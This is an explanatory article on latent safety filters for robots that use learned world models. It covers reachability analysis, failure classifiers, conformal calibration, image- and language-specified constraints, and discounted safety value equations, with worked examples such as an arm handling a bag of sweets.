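# Safety filters and constraints in the latent space of learned world models

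## What is a safety filter, and what is a world model?

A safety filter is the part of a robot's control software that checks each action before the robot carries it out, and replaces or corrects the action if it would lead to harm. A world model is a learned model that encodes what the robot has observed into a vector of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how that vector changes when the robot acts. Engineers long used safety filters mainly to keep vehicles and aircraft from colliding. More recently, researchers have begun to build them inside world models so that robots can also avoid harms that nobody has managed to write as an equation, such as spilling a drink or toppling a vase. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced this approach under the name "latent safety filter" and tested it on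 a robot arm that handles an open bag of sweets. The approach combines work from control theory and machine learning.

### How a filter works

A policy is a rule that turns what the robot currently observes into an action. The policy that pursues the task is called the nominal policy. It may be a hand-written program, a neural network trained on demonstrations, or a human operator with a controller. At every step, the nominal policy proposes an action and the filter checks it. If the action passes, the robot executes it unchanged. Otherwise, a fallback policy takes over, whose only purpose is to keep the robot safe. On Nakamura and colleagues' robot arm, this loop runs 15 times a second.

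The tutorial *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides a filter into a fallback policy, a monitor that decides whether a proposed action preserves safety, and an intervention scheme that determines what happens when it doesn't. The simplest scheme switches to the fallback whenever the monitor rejects the proposed action. This has the advantage of leaving the nominal policy alone until the last moment, but the robot can jerk back and forth if that policy keeps pushing towards the danger. Filters that use control barrier functions avoid some of this jerking by searching for the permitted action closest to the proposed one.

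A safety filter can keep a robot safe indefinitely by checking one action at a time, because the monitor passes an action only if the fallback policy could still keep the robot safe afterwards. If the robot starts in a state that the fallback policy can handle, every action the filter allows leaves it in another such state, so at each later step at least one safe option remains, namely the fallback itself. This induction argument is sound, but it requires the monitor to be right every time, and most of the difficulties with learned filters come from that requirement.

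The filter also works without information about the task. Nakamura and colleagues used the same filter with a human operator and two different learned policies without retraining it.

### Failure, and the point of no return

Suppose a cart is rolling towards a wall at 3 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by at most 2 m/s every second. Its stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, which is 9/4, or 2.25 m. If the wall is 2 m away, a photograph would show the cart intact and clear of the wall, but the cart can no longer avoid a collision. Even with the brakes fully on, it reaches the wall one second later, still moving at 1 m/s.

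The example involves two sets of states that newcomers easily confuse. The failure set contains the states in which the harm has already happened, here the cart at the wall. The unsafe set contains all the states from which the robot can no longer avoid failure. It includes the failure set and, in most problems, many other states. For the cart, it extends 0.25 m from the wall at 1 m/s, 1 m at 2 m/s and 2.25 m at 3 m/s. Because it depends on speed as well as position, you can't tell from a single photograph whether the cart is in the unsafe set.

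A filter has to guard the unsafe set, because one that guarded just the failure set would intervene only when the crash was already under way. Suppose the cart is 2.5 m from the wall, still moving at 3 m/s, and the filter checks an action every tenth of a second. If the nominal policy proposes to coast, the cart will be 2.2 m from the wall at the next check and will need 2.25 m to stop, so the filter rejects that action. If the cart brakes instead, it will be 2.21 m away, moving at 2.8 m/s, and will need only 1.96 m to stop.

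The margin function measures how far a state is from failure, and it is negative inside the failure set. For the cart, it is the distance to the wall. The safety value function gives the worst margin the robot will meet if it acts as safely as it can from now on, so a negative value means the robot can no longer avoid failure. At 2.5 m and 3 m/s, the cart's safety value is 0.25 m, the gap that remains once it has stopped. At 2 m and the same speed, the value is −0.25 m, because the cart would need another 0.25 m to stop.

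Whether a state is unsafe depends on everything the robot could do. If the obstacle were a narrow post and the cart could steer, it could swerve to safety from some of the states where braking is not enough, and the unsafe set would shrink. Some designs don't consider every possible action. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) fix one fallback policy in advance. They count a state as recoverable if that policy avoids failure for a set number of steps and ends in a region where it can keep the robot safe for good, for example by standing still. This is much easier to check, because one can just run the fallback in a simulator. However, the filter also blocks actions that a better fallback would have made harmless.

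### Computing the unsafe set

For the cart, a line of school physics gives the answer. The general method is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, named after the type of differential equation that the safety value satisfies. An engineer supplies the state (the list of numbers that describes the situation), the dynamics (equations for how those numbers change under each action) and the failure set. Working backwards, the computation marks every failure state, then marks every state from which all available actions lead to a marked state, and repeats this second step until no new state qualifies. The marked states are the unsafe set. Real implementations compute a safety value for each state instead of a yes-or-no mark. The fallback policy then takes little extra computation, since it chooses the action that leads to the highest safety value.

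*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the method with two aircraft in cruise. The failure set contains the states in which the aircraft are within five miles of each other horizontally, the minimum separation that the US aviation regulator prescribes. The method finds the states in which the aircraft are still far enough apart but could come too close despite the first aircraft's best possible steering. It treats the second aircraft as an opponent trying to cause a failure, and can treat gusts of wind and other disturbances the same way. A guarantee against the worst case also covers every milder case. The method also handles nonlinear dynamics and failure sets of any shape, which many rival techniques do not.

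Despite these strengths, the method was long confined to collision avoidance, partly because it takes so much computation. The standard approach lays a grid over the state space and stores a value at each grid point, and the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Wang and colleagues give the example of a small car on a race track, described by five variables: two for position, and one each for heading, speed and turning rate. Their grid has 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 points, about 159 million. A sixth variable with only 50 values would raise that to 8 billion. They put the practical limit on standard hardware at about six variables, and *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) also identifies the grid as the reason the classical method is limited to low-dimensional systems.

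The other part is that somebody has to write the inputs by hand. This is easy for collisions, where the state consists of positions and speeds, the equations of motion are well known, and the margin is a distance. The applications Bansal and colleagues list are of this kind: automatic landing, aerial refuelling, flight control for quadrotors, and route planning for many vehicles at once. Writing the inputs is much harder when a robot handles an open bag of sweets. As Nakamura and colleagues point out, the robot cannot directly observe where the sweets lie inside the bag. Even if it could, it would be extremely difficult to write a dynamics model for the gripper, the soft bag, the sweets and the table together. Yet anyone can tell from the camera image that sweets have spilled, so a model that learns from images is the obvious thing to try.

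### What a world model consists of

In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry working models of the physical world in their minds and try out actions on them before acting. The term "world model" now covers such different systems that *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) found no consensus on what it means. A narrower definition is enough for safety filters. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026), a single-author preprint, requires three properties: the latent state must summarise more than the current observation, it must evolve in a way that predicts what comes next, and it must respond to the agent's actions. A video generator that produces plausible footage but takes no account of what the robot does would lack the third property.

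In use, such a model has two parts. The encoder takes in the current observation, typically camera images plus the robot's readings of its own joints, and outputs the latent state z. In many models it also takes in the prediction from the previous step, which gives z a memory and lets it reflect speed, which no single image shows. In one of Nakamura and colleagues' simulated tasks, each camera image has 128 by 128 pixels, or 49,152 colour values, and z is a vector of 544 numbers.

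The transition model takes the latent state and a proposed action a, and predicts the next latent state. During training, the developers compare this prediction with the next observation in a recording, or with its encoding, and adjust the model to shrink the difference. The model learns about bags and sweets from these recordings, so nobody has to supply equations of motion.

Once the transition model works, its output can serve as its next input. The model predicts the next z from the current z and a proposed action, then uses that prediction with another action to predict the z after it. The field calls this imagination, and it lets a filter test a dangerous action without moving the robot. Errors build up along the chain, however, so in their simplest test Nakamura and colleagues limit imagined sequences to 25 steps and start each one from a real recorded observation, to keep them from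 drifting too far from the training data.

A latent safety filter replaces the hand-written parts of reachability analysis with learned ones. The latent state replaces the state, and the transition model replaces the dynamics. The failure set becomes a region of latent space, which a classifier learns from labelled images. Computing the safety value on a grid is infeasible with 544 variables, so the filter has to learn an approximation by trial and error in trajectories simulated by the world model.

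### Three kinds of world model

**Recurrent state-space models** are the world models used in Dreamer, a family of reinforcement-learning agents that learn mostly from trajectories the model predicts. A recurrent network updates the latent state at each step, which helps when the current image leaves something out. The transition model gives a probability distribution over next latent states, so it can represent an action with an uncertain outcome. The versions used in latent safety filters are trained with a decoder that reconstructs the observation from the latent state. This encourages the latent state to keep what the image contains, and it lets a developer view a predicted failure as an image.

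**DINO-WM** starts from DINOv2, a vision network pretrained to extract general-purpose image features. DINOv2 cuts an image into 256 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. That makes 98,304 numbers per image, which is little compression, but the features are far more useful than raw pixels. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then learns to predict the next features from those of the last three steps, together with the actions and joint readings. Training minimises the squared error between predicted and actual features, without reconstructing the image. Because the encoder is already trained, the robot's own data is needed only for learning the transition. For the bag of sweets, Nakamura and colleagues trained on 1,300 recorded trajectories, 1,000 of them random motions.

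**Joint-embedding predictive architectures**, or JEPA models, also predict in latent space without reconstructing the image, but their encoder learns from the prediction task. Yann LeCun, the design's best-known advocate, argues that reconstructing pixels wastes capacity on lighting, texture and other visual detail that is irrelevant to what happens next. The Shanghai team agrees that exact reconstruction should not be the goal, but considers it useful for diagnosis because a poor reconstruction shows what the latent state has lost. JEPA training also needs a safeguard against a trivial solution in which the encoder maps every image to the same vector, making prediction perfect but the model useless. Kim warns that a latent state can be good for predicting future observations and still omit distinctions on which the right action depends. This matters for safety filters because a small hazard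 may be one of those distinctions.

### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

A learned safety value is never exact, so it is risky for a filter to refuse actions only when the value falls below exactly zero. Nakamura and colleagues chose a safety margin by hand, 0.4 in the simulated manipulation task and 0.3 on the real arm. Conformal calibration computes the threshold from data instead. It uses unsafe cases that played no part in training, say 99 of them, and gives each a danger score from the filter, such as the safety value with its sign flipped, so that a high score means dangerous. The user chooses a permitted miss rate δ, say 5%. The rule given by Mootz and colleagues multiplies δ by the number of cases plus one, which gives 0.05 × 100 = 5, and takes the 5th smallest danger score as the threshold. The filter refuses every action that scores at or above it. A new unsafe case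 is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 places in the ordering that it forms with the 99 old ones, and only five of those places lie below the 5th smallest score, so the filter will miss it at most 5% of the time. With N unsafe cases, the lowest miss rate one can enforce is 1/(N+1), as *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes, so 19 cases are enough for 5% in principle. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021), Luo, Zhao and colleagues applied the idea to driver warnings and robotic grasping and found that about 30 cases were enough to keep false alarms low as well. The calculation assumes that new cases resemble the held-out ones. If all the held-out cases were spills from china mugs, for example, the filter may miss more than 5% of spills from paper cups.

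## How can a spill or a breakage be written as a constraint?

The cart's constraint is just the position of the wall minus the position of the cart. A formula for spilled sweets would need the position of every sweet and the outline of a bag that changes shape whenever the gripper pulls on it, and engineers have not agreed on a shorter list of variables. Simulators don't solve the problem either, since Nakamura and colleagues judge current ones inadequate for the dynamics behind such harms, such as the motion of liquids. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Aaron Feldman and colleagues mention a surgical robot that must stay minimally invasive while it handles soft tissue. That requirement is just as hard to write as an equation.

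A person can recognise a spill in a photograph, so Nakamura and colleagues learn the margin function from observations that a person has labelled "safe" or "failed", instead of writing a formula for it.

### Training the classifier

The learned margin function is a small neural network, a classifier, that takes the latent state z and outputs one number, l(z). Training should make that number positive for safe states and negative for failed ones. It does so by reducing a loss, a measure of how wrong the current outputs are:

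loss = average over safe examples of max(0, m − l(z)) + average over failed examples of max(0, m + l(z))

Here m is the required margin, a positive number that the developer chooses beforehand. The formula is a two-sided hinge loss. An example has zero loss if its score is on the correct side of zero by at least m, and otherwise the loss increases linearly with the shortfall. With m = 1, a safe state that scores 0.2 has the right sign but a loss of 0.8, because it is 0.8 short of the margin. A failed state that scores −1.3 has zero loss. A failed state that scores 0.5, which the classifier has mistaken for safe, has a loss of 1.5.

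Two details of the formula prevent useless solutions. The margin m has to be positive, because if it were zero, a classifier that output zero for everything would have a perfect loss. The loss also averages safe and failed examples separately, because failures are rare. With 99 safe examples and one failed one, a classifier that gives every state a score of 1 has a loss of 2 on the failed example and 0 on the others. A single average over all 100 would be only 0.02, even though the classifier misses the failure. With separate averages the loss is 2, and the classifier has to learn to recognize failures to reduce it.

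The loss does not fix the size of the scores. One safe state may score 1.1 and another 40, and both give zero loss, although the second is not necessarily any further from a spill. Nakamura and colleagues therefore pass the score through the tanh function, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, before they compute the safety value. A score of 0.2 stays at about 0.2, a score of 1 becomes 0.76, and 5 and 40 both end up at almost exactly 1. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) describes another remedy, which penalises the classifier during training if its slope departs from a target value at points picked between a failed latent state and a safe one. This keeps the score from jumping as a state crosses into the failure set. Neither remedy turns the score into a physical distance, so a margin of 0.5 for the sweets cannot be converted into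 centimetres or grams.

Nakamura and colleagues trained the classifier together with the world model in their simulated tasks, but for the real bag of sweets they trained the world model first. They point out that training the classifier afterwards makes it possible to label only a subset of the recordings. However, the labels then have no influence on what the latent state retains.

### The labelling rule is the specification

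The rule that labels training examples "safe" or "failed" defines harm for the filter. The rules in published experiments are short and can miss some harms.

In one of Nakamura and colleagues' simulated tasks, a robot arm has to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking the red ones over. A red block counts as fallen when it is within 1 radian (57 degrees) of the ground plane, which means it leans more than 33 degrees from upright. The rule is meant to let the arm touch, push and tilt the red blocks, which an ordinary collision constraint would forbid. However, it would miss a red block that slid off the table upright or cracked without tipping. It also depends on the block's angle, which the simulator supplies but which is not directly available outside a simulator.

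For the real sweets, the lead author labelled all 1,300 recordings by hand. In each recording with a spill, he marked the frame where it occurred. Earlier frames counted as safe and later ones as failed. This took about 2.5 hours, or seven seconds per recording. The method suits harms that persist. It would mislabel a recording in which a pan overheats and then cools, because the frames after it cooled would still count as failures.

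*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses numerical thresholds to define failure in two cooking tasks. In the first, a robot tilts an opaque bottle over a plate. The label is "failed" if more than five grains of rice are visible outside the bottle in the colour image, so the rule ignores a spill of four grains and presumably any grains hidden behind the bottle. In the second, the robot holds a pan of wax over a hotplate. The label is "failed" if the average brightness of the wax in an infrared image exceeds 0.75, which corresponds to about 72°C. Averaging makes the rule robust to a noisy pixel, but the rule would miss one scorched spot in an otherwise cool pan.

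All of these rules reduce the severity of a failure to a yes or no. Six spilled grains of rice get the same label as a whole bottle, and one lost sweet gets the same label as an emptied bag. The hinge loss makes the problem worse because it is zero once a failed state scores below −m, and tanh compresses any differences that remain. Training therefore gives the fallback policy little incentive to keep an unavoidable spill small. When Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter, they separately measured the share of the bag that spilled, because the yes-or-no count would have hidden it. A developer who cares about severity could train on a graded score instead, but someone would have to decide how much worse it is to spill sixty grains than six.

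The labels so far have come from simulators, a thermal camera and an author who labeled by hand. Nakamura and colleagues believe that vision-language models, which answer questions about images, could label failures that are easy to see, but they did not try it. Such a model would save the 2.5 hours of hand labeling. Its labels would depend on its own criterion for a spill, so developers would need to check them against human labels before trusting the resulting failure set.

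### Learning from the moment a person says stop

Feldman and colleagues require even less work from the labeller. A person watches a robot policy run, usually in simulation, and stops it when it looks unsafe. The state at that moment goes into a list of error states. The person doesn't have to explain what was wrong, and most frames need no label.

The method then treats a new state as suspect if it lies within a certain radius of any error state on the list. Conformal calibration sets this radius. For each error state, the method finds the distance to its nearest neighbour among the other error states, and sorts these distances. With 25 error states and a permitted miss rate δ of 20%, it multiplies 26 by 0.8, rounds 20.8 up to 21, and uses the 21st smallest distance as the radius. The next error state will then fall within the radius of a listed one at least 80% of the time, provided that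 it comes from the same policy under the same conditions. The same 25 examples serve as both the list and the calibration data, so the method needs no separate held-out set, which matters when failures are scarce. A refined version also subtracts the distance to the nearest known safe state, which keeps the guarantee and produces fewer false alarms.

This guarantee covers detection but includes no lead time. An alarm that sounds at the moment the person would have stopped the run counts as a success, even if the robot can no longer avoid the crash. Feldman and colleagues address this through the labels. The person can stop the run early, when a collision seems imminent, or one can mark the state several steps before the failure. Early stopping replaces some of the computation needed to predict the unsafe set with the annotator's judgement.

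The approach also works on images. In a photorealistic simulator, one author watched 200 flights of a quadcopter meant to fly through a gate, and stopped 45 when he judged that it would miss. The system compressed each camera image to 400 numbers and measured distances between the compressed images. Averaged over 20 random splits of the data, the rate of missed detections stayed below the chosen level with every compression method. Principal component analysis, a classical technique fitted to this small dataset, gave fewer false alarms than CLIP, a large pretrained vision model. The guarantee holds for any latent state, but a poor one causes more false alarms.

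A warning still has to lead to a better action. Feldman and colleagues tested this on a simulated quadcopter whose controller had no information about the obstacles in the room and crashed in 52% of flights. Forbidding the controller from entering the suspect region reduced collisions only to 32%. The controller now took routes that nobody had judged, and its crashes moved to the corners of the obstacles. Collisions fell to 14% over 50 flights when the system kept the original controller until its plan entered the suspect region, then steered towards the nearest recorded safe flight. Stop signals collected from one policy cover only that policy's mistakes, so they lose their value when the policy starts making different ones.

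The same work also shows that such a constraint depends on who labels the data. In a second experiment, an author watched 100 simulated flights through a furnished room and flagged 52, some for passing too close above a table and others for going through a ladder instead of around it. Another observer might well have accepted the flights close to the table. In 30 flights with a real quadcopter, the modified controller flew higher over the table and avoided the ladder, although its danger score occasionally exceeded the limit. When two people label, Feldman and colleagues suggest building one suspect region per person and checking whether each region covers the other person's stops. If it doesn't, the robot can respect both regions, though this causes more interruptions.

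### Harms that leave no mark in the labels

Some harms occur after the action that causes them. Wax keeps melting for a while after the robot lifts the pan, so Kim and colleagues require their filter to act before the wax reaches the limit. A safety value can in principle account for delayed effects, but only if the recordings run long enough to show them. If the harm appears after the recording ends, as with food that spoils overnight, every frame is labeled "safe" and the classifier learns to classify those frames as safe.

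Other harms never show up in the robot's own sensor data. Their labels can come from a better instrument, as the infrared labels for the wax did, but a classifier given only colour images then has little information for detecting these harms. A later section covers this problem.

Some failures are missing from the training data because nobody recorded them. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their filter protects only against outcomes the world model can predict, so the training data must include some failures. They had to spill sweets in 150 demonstrations. For a robot that might break a vase or burn someone, collecting such data is expensive or unacceptable.

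Feldman and colleagues measured what happens when a type of failure is absent from the data. Their simulated room had pillars on both sides. When every recorded flight had started on one side, the warning system's miss rate climbed steeply as more test flights started on the other side. But when flights from that other side made up a quarter of the recorded flights, the miss rate stayed near the intended 5% however often they occurred in the test. So the data need not closely match real-world frequencies, as long as each type of failure appears. But one has to know the types in advance.

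Finally, a picture may show harm in one setting and success in another. In the rice experiment, rice on the plate is the failure, but at dinner time it would be the goal, and the picture would look much the same. A classifier with a fixed definition of failure cannot accommodate both, and Nakamura and colleagues note that each additional constraint requires computing a new safety value.

### Naming the constraint with a picture

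*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) addresses constraints that change from one use to the next. The robot sweeps small objects across a table with a brush. The user may first want a certain region kept clear, then later want the objects collected there and a different region kept clear. The user specifies the constraint with an image of the unwanted outcome, such as a photograph of the objects in the forbidden region, and a single filter adjusts to it without retraining.

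The first step is to encode the constraint image into a latent state, like any other observation. The filter then needs to measure how closely the current situation resembles the one in the image. A yes-or-no classifier can't do this because it was trained for one failure and doesn't measure how near the robot is to another. Agrawal and colleagues use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Before comparing the two latent states, they use a small network, the failure projector, to map them to new vectors that keep the features relevant to failure. They train this network on pairs of images with known similarity scores, so that the cosine similarity of the projected vectors matches the scores.

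The margin function is the negative of a state's similarity to the constraint image, and a state belongs to the failure set if its margin is at or below a threshold ε. If ε is −0.7, a state with similarity 0.9 has a margin of −0.9 and counts as a failure, but a state with similarity 0.4 has a margin of −0.4 and does not. Raising ε to −0.3 would enlarge the failure set to include the second state.

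Conformal calibration picks that threshold. The user supplies held-out pairs of images and marks which pairs count as "the same failure". The method chooses ε so that, for a new pair of the same kind, the first image falls inside the failure set of the second with probability at least 1 − δ. To keep the robot farther from failures, the user can mark loosely similar pairs as matching or lower δ.

The last step is training the safety value, which takes the constraint as an extra input. For each simulated trajectory, Agrawal and colleagues draw a random image from the world model's training data as the thing to avoid. Over enough trajectories, the filter is trained to avoid nearly everything in that data. This step doesn't require anyone to label failures in advance, because any image can serve as the constraint.

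They first tested the method on a simulated car that drives at a constant 1 m/s and can only steer, with constraint images that showed the car at the place to be avoided. They started the car from 250 states in which an escape was known to exist, and the fallback policy kept it out of the forbidden zone in 92.4% of them. A filter trained for a single fixed zone succeeded in 90.8%, and a filter that could take any zone but received the true positions instead of images succeeded in 98.8%. The flexible filter was weaker as a monitor than the specialised filter, misclassifying 8.2% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 4.1%.

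The projector was essential to the constraint. When the system compared latent states directly, the filter classified 48% of unsafe states as safe, because two images of the car can be alike in many ways unrelated to its position. The safety value, however, needs more than the projected vectors. When Agrawal and colleagues gave it only those, the fallback policy's success rate fell to 50.4%, because the projection had discarded the car's heading, which the policy needs to plan an escape.

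The threshold controlled the size of the zone. When the calibration sets defined failure as coming within 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m, the closest approach averaged 0.377, 0.477 and 0.569 m. But the car still entered the zone in 8 to 12% of the trials. This may be partly because the calibration covers only the similarity measure, while Agrawal and colleagues apply the same threshold to the learned safety value, assuming its errors are small.

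On a real arm, they recorded 30 sweeps that pushed chocolates towards a forbidden region and replayed each one with the filter switched on. For comparison, they trained three ordinary latent filters, each for a different fixed region, and used whichever corresponded to the constraint image. The flexible filter had a higher success rate. The results are described somewhat unclearly, but the chocolates appear to have come too close in under 2% of the recorded states. The clearest difference came with an image of a region between two of the fixed ones, where only the flexible filter registered the sweep as unsafe.

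In both experiments, the similarity scores used to train the projector measured closeness in position, based on the car's coordinates in one and the chocolates' pixel coordinates in the other. An engineer could have written either constraint as a distance. But to have the robot avoid "anything like this broken cup", someone would have to supply scores for how similar two breakages are. Agrawal and colleagues leave such measures, and ways of learning them from fewer labels, to future work. They also claim that the method adapts only to images the world model saw in training, so their claim doesn't cover a photograph of a new kind of accident.

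Words might be a more natural way to express a constraint, since "don't let the brush touch the glass" covers many pictures at once. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compares a single filter that takes its constraint as a sentence with separate filters for each constraint, on the same 50 scenes per task. When the filters worked from images, the general one collided in 46% of Safe Grab scenes and 72% of Safe Wipe scenes, compared with 56% and 58% for the separate filters. Collision rates were high for both designs, but results were better with explicit obstacle positions, which the researchers attribute to the filter not having to infer those positions from pixels.

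## How does the filter tell that a failure can no longer be avoided?

The classifier detects a spill only once there are sweets on the table, which is too late to prevent it. The filter therefore also needs the safety value V, which estimates whether a failure can still be avoided. Nakamura and colleagues showed the difference in their simulated task with the red blocks by replaying a 28-step sequence in which the arm knocks the blocks over. The classifier's score turned negative only in the final frame, when the blocks had fallen all the way. The safety value turned negative at step 14, when the arm had pushed the blocks so hard that they would fall whatever it did next.

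### The safety Bellman equation

To find the worst margin still ahead directly, one would have to try every sequence of actions, and with three possible actions and 25 steps there are about 847 billion of them. The safety Bellman equation avoids this by relating the value of each state to the values of the states one step later:

V(z) = min{ l(z), max over a of V(z′) }

Here z′ is the latent state that follows z under action a. The worst margin from now on is the lower of the present margin and the worst margin from the next state on, and the robot picks the action that makes the latter as high as possible. V appears on both sides, so a solution is a fixed point, meaning a function that the right-hand side reproduces unchanged.

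Suppose a bag of sweets is falling open but nothing has spilled yet. The classifier gives this state a margin of 0.4, but every available action leads to a spill with value −1. The state's value V is the smaller of its margin and the best value any action can lead to, so V is −1 and the state is already in the unsafe set. If one action, say lowering the bag, led to a state with value 0.3, then V would be 0.3 and the fallback policy would choose that action. The same equation therefore gives both the monitor, which checks V, and the fallback policy, which picks the action with the best value.

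Because a recurrent state-space model predicts a distribution over next states, Nakamura and colleagues average the value over the predicted outcomes, which they write as an expectation E:

V(z) = min{ l(z), max over a of E[V(z′)] }

With DINO-WM, which predicts a single next state, the expectation drops out.

### Why the equation needs a discount

Such an equation may have more than one solution, so solving it by repeated substitution can give the wrong answer. This method starts with a guess of V for every state, computes the right-hand side, uses the result as the next guess, and repeats. Suppose a bag rests on the table with a margin of 0.4 and the robot can leave it alone, so that the state leads back to itself. The equation becomes V = min{0.4, V}, which every number up to 0.4 satisfies. The right answer is 0.4, but repeated substitution from a guess of −3 would stay at −3, and the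 filter would wrongly conclude that failure can no longer be avoided.

Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, avoids this problem by discounting future rewards. But it adds rewards up, and a sum is the wrong measure of safety. Ten steps with a margin of 0.4 followed by a spill at −1 add up to 3, which looks good, while the worst margin is −1. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, worked out a discounted problem based on the minimum instead of the sum. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, then showed how standard reinforcement-learning algorithms could use a discount of this kind. Nakamura and colleagues take over the 2019 version and apply it to latent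 states:

V(z) = (1 − γ) l(z) + γ min{ l(z), max over a of E[V(z′)] }

*Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) interprets the discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, as the probability that the episode continues after the current step. If it continues, the original equation applies; otherwise, only the present margin counts.

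For the resting bag with γ = 0.9, a guess of −3 becomes 0.04 − 2.7 = −2.66 after one round and about 0.38 after fifty, approaching 0.4, which is now the only solution. In general, each round of updating shrinks the largest difference between two guesses to at most γ times its size. Such an update is called a contraction, and repeating it leads to the same answer from any starting point.

Fisac and colleagues compared the values they learned in this way with analytic and numerical solutions, then learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables, about three times as many as a grid can handle. Their systems had known state variables, whereas Nakamura and colleagues used a world model for both the state and the dynamics. Later work, such as *When World Models Lie* (2026), still uses the discounted equation.

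### How discounting hides distant failures

Discounting mixes the present margin into every value, so a state can have a positive value even when failure is unavoidable. In the bag example, suppose the bag will spill in n steps whatever the robot does, and its margin is 0.4 until then. With γ = 0.9, the state one step before the spill has the value 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.86, and the state before that has 0.04 + 0.9 × (−0.86) = −0.73. In general, the value is 0.4 − 1.4 × 0.9ⁿ, which is −0.04 at n = 11 and just above zero at n = 12. A filter that refused only negative values would therefore accept a state from which a spill is certain in 12 steps, or 0.8 seconds on a robot that acts 15 times a second.

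Any error from discounting makes a state look safer than it is. The discounted equation averages the present margin with a value that is never higher than that margin, so the result can't be lower than the undiscounted value. Hsu and colleagues point out this weakness and show that a related equation, for tasks in which the robot must reach a goal as well as avoid failure, errs on the side of caution instead.

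Nakamura and colleagues set γ to 0.9999, which keeps the doomed bag's value negative whenever the spill is less than about 12,500 steps away. At 15 steps a second that is 14 minutes, far longer than it takes to lift a bag. However, a higher γ slows learning. Under exact updating, the error of the first guess is sure to fall to 1% of its original size after 44 rounds with γ = 0.9, but only after about 46,000 rounds with γ = 0.9999. Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same conflict in the 2018 formulation. Its safe set becomes exact only as γ approaches 1, where the guarantee of convergence is lost. A common compromise is to start training with a low γ and raise it towards 1.

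Another option is to discount the margin itself, so that a spill in n steps counts as −1 × γⁿ. That number shrinks but never changes sign. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, prove that an equation of this kind also has a single solution that repeated updating will find. For the doomed bag, the three choices give these values:

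| Steps before the spill | 2019 equation, γ = 0.9 | 2019 equation, γ = 0.9999 | Discounted margin, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.86 | −1.00 | −0.90 |
| 5 | −0.43 | −1.00 | −0.59 |
| 12 | 0.005 | −1.00 | −0.28 |
| 30 | 0.34 | −1.00 | −0.04 |

The last column has the right sign everywhere, but a value as close to 0 as −0.04 is hard for a neural network to learn. A bag that stays safe forever would have a value of 0, because its positive margin also shrinks towards 0. If the learned value is off by 0.05, the filter could then confuse a safe bag with one that will spill in 30 steps. El-Hajj and colleagues report close agreement with conventional solutions in numerical experiments, but a latent state with hundreds of variables is a much harder case.

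*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) avoids the discount by looking only a fixed number of steps ahead. The updates then converge without it, but the value doesn't reflect failures beyond that horizon.

### How averaging hides rare failures

The expectation in the latent equation creates a separate problem. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of causing a spill, with value −1, and a 90% chance of leaving the bag in a state with value 0.5. The average is 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.35, which is above the threshold of 0.3 that Nakamura and colleagues used on their real arm. A filter that followed the average would allow the action, and the sweets would spill one time in ten. With a threshold of zero, it would allow the action as long as the chance of a spill was below one in three.

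Nakamura and colleagues mention in passing that a risk measure or a worst case could replace the average. The risk measure they name is the conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst outcomes. If it covers the worst 20% in this example, half of those outcomes are spills, so the result is −0.25 and the filter refuses the action. The other option is to draw several predictions from the model and keep the lowest value. Ten draws would include at least one spill 65% of the time, and thirty draws 96% of the time. Both options make the filter more cautious, and a filter that used the strict worst case over every outcome possible under the model might refuse almost any movement of an open bag. The developer has to decide how likely a spill may be, and using the average sets that limit implicitly.

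Models that predict a single next state have this problem too. Minimising squared error pushes such a model towards predicting the average of the outcomes in its data, so when a spill is uncertain, the predicted state may lie between an intact bag and a spilled one. The classifier's training data contains no real image of such a state, so its score there could be anything.

### Training inside the world model

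Training on a real bag would mean spilling sweets thousands of times, so the learning algorithm trains in simulation, using the world model. It encodes a random observation from the recordings as a latent state. The policy chooses an action, the world model predicts the next latent state, and the classifier scores it. The algorithm then computes the right-hand side of the discounted equation, using its current estimate of V for the next state, and moves its estimate for the present state a little towards the result. In the car experiment, it starts again from another recorded observation after 25 simulated steps.

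The car in that experiment has only three possible actions, so a single network can estimate the value of each, and the fallback policy takes the action with the highest value. A robot arm has infinitely many possible actions, so Nakamura and colleagues train a second network alongside the first to propose the highest-value action.

The world model's weights stay frozen throughout. The robot gathers no further experience while it learns to be safe, so it causes no further spills. Freezing the model also gives the algorithm a fixed problem to solve. The disadvantage is that nothing corrects the model's mistakes, so the algorithm may learn to rely on an escape that works in the model but not in reality.

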